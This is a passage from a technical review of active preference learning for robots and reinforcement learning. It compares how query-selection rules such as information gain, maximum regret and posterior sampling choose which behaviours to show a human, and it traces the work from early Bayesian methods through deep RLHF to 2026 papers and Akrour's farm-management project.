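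These results show that the choice of rule can make a difference that people notice within 15 answers. They provide less evidence about active choice in general, because with simulated users, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions. The human participants had also ranked the features in plain language beforehand, which helped them answer consistently, but someone learning from scratch might not have such a list.

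Another way to reduce wrong answers is to let the expert say "about equal", as in the e-puck test. In the model of Bıyık and colleagues, she gives this answer with probability (e^(2δ) − 1)·P(x)·P(y), where δ is the smallest difference she can perceive. Their simulations use δ = 1. With this value, a simulated user who sees two identical runs says "about equal" 46% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

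The learner can also decide when to stop. It subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when even the best question scores below zero. Stopping is then optimal because an answer can't be expected to provide more information later than it would now. But someone has to express the value of a person's time in bits. A penalty in units of utility, which EPU would allow, seems easier to judge.

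### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith showed in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) that different weight vectors often lead to the same behaviour. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values.

Their rule considers only behaviours that are optimal for some weight vector. Let P be the best behaviour under w_P and Q the best under w_Q. When utility is a reward, the regret of choosing P although w_Q is correct is the share of the achievable utility that the robot would lose:

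r(P, w_Q) = 1 − (w_Q·P) / (w_Q·Q)

The learner shows the pair with the highest value of

p(w_P) · p(w_Q) · [ r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P) ]

In the example with two value systems, only a and c are optimal for some w. Each has a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89, under the weights for which the other is optimal, so the rule selects {a, c}, which is also the pair with the highest EUS.

The rule uses only two weight vectors at a time, whereas EUS averages over all of them. The three-state example from the 2014 search shows the difference. The behaviours were p = (0.6, 0.2, 0), q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and r = (0, 0, 1), and the expert valued exactly one state. Maximum regret is the same for {p, r} and {q, r}, because an expert who values the first state gets nothing from r, and one who values the third gets nothing from p or q. EUS is higher for {q, r}, at 0.67 against 0.60, because q averages 0.5 over the first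 two states and p averages 0.4. Regret is also a ratio, so adding a constant to every utility can change which pair it selects, but does not change which pair EUS selects.

Wilde and colleagues compared their maximum regret rule with information gain over 10 questions, averaging 200 runs per task. On the car with four features, information gain gave more accurate weights, but the resulting paths were about equally good. With extra features, maximum regret brought the median path error close to zero by the eighth question, while information gain still had a median of about 0.05 after ten. In a navigation task with 19 features, maximum regret led to the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 0.15 after eight.

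The regret questions were also easier for the simulated users, who answered 94% of them correctly on the simple car task, compared with 84% of the information-gain questions. This is a side effect of showing behaviours that differ greatly in value. Wilde and colleagues left a study with people to future work.

They also tested whether a good result in one traffic situation predicts a good result in another. The path error had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in new situations, while the weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. In the navigation task, neither predicted the error in new situations, because the features described particular areas that a different route might never cross. The earlier worry about reusing a learned score elsewhere therefore applies to path-based learning too.

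### Posterior sampling

Volume removal, information gain and maximum regret all score many pairs and pick the best. Posterior sampling doesn't score pairs at all. In the version by Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the learner keeps one belief about the reward of each state and action and another about where each action leads. For every question it does the following:

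1. Draw a reward function r̃₁ and a transition table p̃₁ at random from the two beliefs.
2. Compute the best policy for that draw, π₁ = argmax V(p̃₁, r̃₁).
3. Repeat both steps independently to get π₂.
4. Run π₁ and π₂, ask which run was better, and update both beliefs.

When the learner is uncertain, the two draws differ and give different policies. As it becomes more certain, both policies tend towards the best one, so the learner explores less over time without needing a parameter like the α used in 2011.

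In the example with two value systems, each draw produces a or c with equal probability. Half the time the expert sees {a, c}, the best pair available; otherwise she has to compare a behaviour with itself. EUS would never waste a question like this, but posterior sampling takes much less computation. It solves two control problems per question, compared with up to about 100 in the 2014 search. According to Akrour, Wu and colleagues reduced this to one in 2024 by reusing the previous policy as one of the pair, much as APRIL reused u*.

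The aim is also different. Novoseller and colleagues minimise the cumulative regret, which is the total utility lost while learning:

regret = Σ [ 2V(π*) − V(π₁) − V(π₂) ]

where π* is the best policy and the sum covers all questions. This counts every poor run, including those that the robot makes only to learn something. It suits settings in which a trial costs as much as an answer, whereas the Paris algorithms could run many trials between questions.

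Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected regret eventually grows no faster than S·√(2AT·log A), with S states, A actions and T time steps. The bound on average regret per step therefore tends to zero, halving each time T quadruples. They describe this as the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It requires finitely many states and an expert whose probability of preferring a run rises linearly with the margin. This is the 2013 noise model with a single fixed threshold at least as high as the largest possible margin.

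The experiments again used simulated experts. The learner clearly outperformed an older algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz, and performed nearly as well as one that received the true reward at every step. On a version of RiverSwim where staying near the start earns a small reward, it mostly did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost perfect ones, because the noise helped it move away from the start.

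*APReL* (2021), a software library, includes volume removal, information gain, regret and posterior sampling as rules for choosing queries. Researchers can therefore run these rules on the same task, which was rarely possible when Wirth and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017.

### What deep learning gave up

All of these rules need a belief over the score, and posterior sampling and the 2014 search also need a new policy for each question. Both require a lot of computation with deep neural networks. Akrour noted in his November 2024 talk that training a policy can take several hours to several days. At that speed, the 100 policy searches that the 2014 learner could make for one question would take weeks.

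Christiano and colleagues made preference learning practical for deep networks in 2017. Akrour lists three concessions:

- *Stored clips.* The robot follows a policy that maximizes the average learned reward and stores its runs. The learner then picks pairs from this store, so nothing generates a behaviour to answer a particular question.
- *A rough measure of uncertainty.* In place of a belief, the learner trains three networks on the same answers. They differ only in their random starting weights.
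- *Disagreement.* The learner asks about the pairs for which the three networks' predicted probabilities vary the most.

Choosing queries by disagreement avoids the worst failure of volume removal, because all three networks predict 50:50 for two identical clips, so the variance is zero. But the variance measures only how much the networks differ about a pair, not whether either clip is good. Akrour suspects that this method explores too much and doubts that three networks trained on the same data capture the real uncertainty.

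Christiano and colleagues could test their method with people who were not experts, on a much larger scale than the earlier work. Contractors watched short clips from Atari games and took three to five seconds per answer. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, or roughly 360 to 6,000 answers at that rate. The results were nearly as good as with simulated answers based on the true score. In the driving game Enduro, the people's answers worked better, apparently because they rewarded intermediate progress. The method failed in Q*bert, which Akrour considers too abstract to judge from clips.

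Several contractors shared the work on a task, and Akrour objects that this defeats the purpose of learning what one person wants. The 2014 learner was meant to adapt to one person, and nobody would answer thousands of questions to personalise one robot.

### Filling the store and narrowing it

A learner that picks its queries from stored clips can't find a good one if the clips are all bad or similar, as is usual at the start. In 2021, Lee and colleagues had the robot explore before it received any answers, trying to maximize the entropy of the stored states so that they would be as varied as possible. According to Akrour, this pre-training reduced the number of answers needed on several simulated locomotion tasks. The 2011 algorithm had used entropy similarly to choose its first demonstration.

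In 2024, by contrast, Hu and colleagues restricted the store to the most recent runs and chose pairs from it at random, using a single network and no measure of uncertainty. This outperformed the methods they compared it with. The likely reason is that the learner needs accurate scores mainly for the robot's current behaviour, an argument that Brochu and colleagues had made in 2007.

The result also supports Wirth and colleagues' suggestion that well-controlled random exploration may be enough. But recent runs of the same policy differ only because its actions are partly random, so Akrour asks whether people could rank them. Similar runs led to more errors in the 2013 grid world, and this problem would not show up in experiments that simulate answers without such errors.

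### Are 500 answers still necessary?

Akrour wrote in 2024 that deep preference-based methods need 500 or more answers, "orders of magnitude" more than earlier methods that actively generated their questions. The survey he cites gives a range of 5 to 40, so 500 is 12 to 100 times as many. The comparison is rough because the older tasks were simpler and many of the older learners had hand-made features or a simulator.

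In September 2026, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used 60 answers per task, well below his figure, to train neural networks to score behaviour. Their 12 tasks included a maze, simulated walking robots and a robot hand that twirls a pen.

They made a belief over a neural network affordable by restricting it to a small subspace. Their networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, so the connections between those layers alone account for 4,096 weights. A table of how the uncertainties of these weights are related would have nearly 17 million entries. Zhou and Biyik write the full list of weights θ as

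θ = A·z + θ₀

where θ₀ is a starting point, z is a list of only 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that converts changes in z into changes in θ. The table for z has 40,000 entries. After each answer, the learner updates its belief over z with an extended Kalman filter, a method from engineering that tracks an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. It then samples 100 networks from the belief and uses them to calculate the information gain of possible questions. Training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble of five networks.

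Zhou and Biyik also compared information gain, disagreement and entropy as rules for choosing questions, testing them with their own method and four others. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. The popular disagreement rule did worse than random choice with at least one of them.

Policies trained on the learned scores performed as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. Akrour's 500 is therefore no longer a general minimum for learning a useful neural score. But a program gave the 60 answers, and the policies also learned from existing recordings, some from expert-level controllers, so the robot didn't have to discover good behaviour. The main experiments also began with a small labelled warm-up set, though Zhou and Biyik report that their method is still effective without one.

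The experiments are also poor evidence that better questions lead to better behaviour. The five methods differed in how well they predicted answers, but all produced policies of similar quality.

### Asking about the decision again

Several recent papers return to the idea behind EUS and EPU, that a question should help the learner decide what to do. The results in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) illustrate the case for this. Its method, CRED, aims to maximize information gain about the reward. Compared with the best alternative, CRED reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% in a grid world and 97% on street maps, but the accuracy of the resulting policy rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively. On the street maps, policy accuracy had started at 90% because the reward strongly favoured reaching the goal, so a more accurate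 reward could improve it only slightly.

*OPRIDE* (2026) objects that both disagreement and information gain may refine the reward in parts of the state space that the best policy never visits. It cites the 2011 Paris paper for the idea of exploration, and chooses questions that are informative about the best policy rather than the reward. It works with recorded data, so like Christiano's learner it can only ask about runs that already exist.

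A related proposal for medicine is *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026). Clinicians compare pairs of outcomes, and the learner wants to know Ψₓ, the proportion of patients of type x for whom the treatment is preferable. This proportion alone determines the best treatment policy. The learner scores a question c with answer V by

I(Ψₓ; V | answers so far, c)

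and averages the score over the patients it has to treat. An answer that would improve the estimate of w without affecting this proportion scores zero.

Both proposals still count bits, regardless of the stakes. In the example with two value systems, every pair that separates them still provides one bit if answers are error-free, so the pairs remain tied. A bit that decides between two almost equally good policies also counts as much as one that prevents a disaster, whereas EPU accounts for the difference.

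*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a measure close to EPU. It values a question by the reward an assistant can expect if it acts after hearing the answer, adjusted for the cost of asking. The assistant compares this with the value of acting at once. In the two-value example, an error-free answer raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9, so asking is worthwhile if its cost is below 0.4. Like EPU, the measure accounts for only the next question.

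EUS itself reappears under another name in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). A robot suggests an action x to a person who already has an option o, and can choose its suggestion in three ways:

| Name of the rule | What the robot maximizes | In the terms used earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | the expected value of the better of x and o | EUS with one option fixed and no errors |
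| Collaborative | the expected value of whichever option the person picks | the same with errors |
| Corporate | the probability that the person picks x | the chance of beating u* |

In the two-value example with o = u*, the person accepts a, b and c equally often, so the corporate rule can't choose among them. The natural rule picks c. Maximizing the acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't favour the most useful suggestion.

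Other recent work keeps separate terms for exploring and exploiting. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a weight α to choose between strong candidates and uncertain comparisons. This weight plays much the same role as the α that Akrour and colleagues dropped in 2012. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour use randomised exploration to generate the runs. The learner then selects a batch of informative pairs, so several people can answer at the same time. They prove guarantees for both the regret during learning and the final policy.

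*QUIVER* (2026) addresses the trade-off between asking questions and running trials, which the early query counts left out. At each step of an evolutionary search, its learner either asks a question or evaluates another candidate, whichever has the greater expected improvement per unit of cost. It measures the benefit of a question in bits and that of an evaluation in expected utility. *QUIVER* treats the two as comparable, but their definitions don't set how much utility a bit is worth, so the balance between them depends on the scale of the utilities.

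### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The noise models so far assume that an expert errs at random around one hidden score. Zhou and Biyik also trained their learners on crowd-sourced answers, and none of the five methods predicted those answers well. They attribute this to the mixture of preferences among the annotators, since the learners' belief can represent only one set of preferences at a time. This result is more worrying than slow learning, because better questions can't help a model that is unable to represent the answers.

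Even a single person may deviate systematically from a fixed score. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) considers a person who judges a range of possible outcomes instead of one run. Suppose she prefers a route that always takes 10 minutes to one that takes 5 or 13 minutes with equal probability, although the second is faster on average. A learning algorithm based on the assumption that she maximizes expected utility may misattribute her choice to some other feature of the first route, and more such answers would only reinforce the error. The proposed model therefore allows for people who overweight unlikely outcomes or treat losses differently from gains. It improved learning in a simulated navigation task but has not yet been validated with human participants.

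People may also overlook part of what they are shown. For each question in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the learner gives each feature its own rationality value β, which controls how strongly that feature influences the answer. A β of zero means the person ignores the feature. The 2013 noise model had only one threshold for the total margin, so it couldn't represent someone who notices the robot's speed but misses its distance from a wall. However, the 2026 learner sets β before it asks, so a wrong assumption about the person's attention would distort what it learns from the answer.

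A simpler remedy is to choose runs that people can tell apart. *DAPPER* (2025) compares runs from different policies and considers how easy they are to distinguish, whereas Hu and colleagues draw both runs from recent versions of one policy.

### Akrour's return to the problem

Akrour now leads NeuRL, a French research project on deep reinforcement learning from preferences, with a budget of 292,376 euros over 48 months from February 2024. In *Neuro-Incremental Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Akrour describes a plan for a program that learns to manage a farm through a season according to the individual farmer's preferences, without help from a reinforcement learning expert.

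As in the swarm problem, the reward for this task is hard to write down. A farmer has to weigh several conflicting aims, and two farmers may weigh them differently. Unlike the swarm problem, this task has an established simulator, DSSAT, which has simulated crop growth for over 30 years and covers 42 crops. The learner decides when to plant, and when and how much to water and fertilise. In his 2024 talk, Akrour said that 500 answers would probably be too many for this use.

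He proposes to make the old policy searches between questions practical again, which requires a reliable optimiser that needs little data. NeuRL's networks are meant to grow during training, which should keep them from forgetting what they have learned. They should also provide a model of the task that the learner can reuse whenever the score changes.

Two papers so far match parts of this plan. *StaQ* (2025) presents a method for updating policies. It probably belongs to the project, since it says that a grant from the same 2023 funding programme supported Davey and Driss. The 2026 paper by Driss and colleagues is about the questions, and argues that current deep methods explore the space of preferences poorly and often settle too early on a mediocre policy. Driss and colleagues train a population of policies instead of one, which gives the learner more varied behaviour to ask about.
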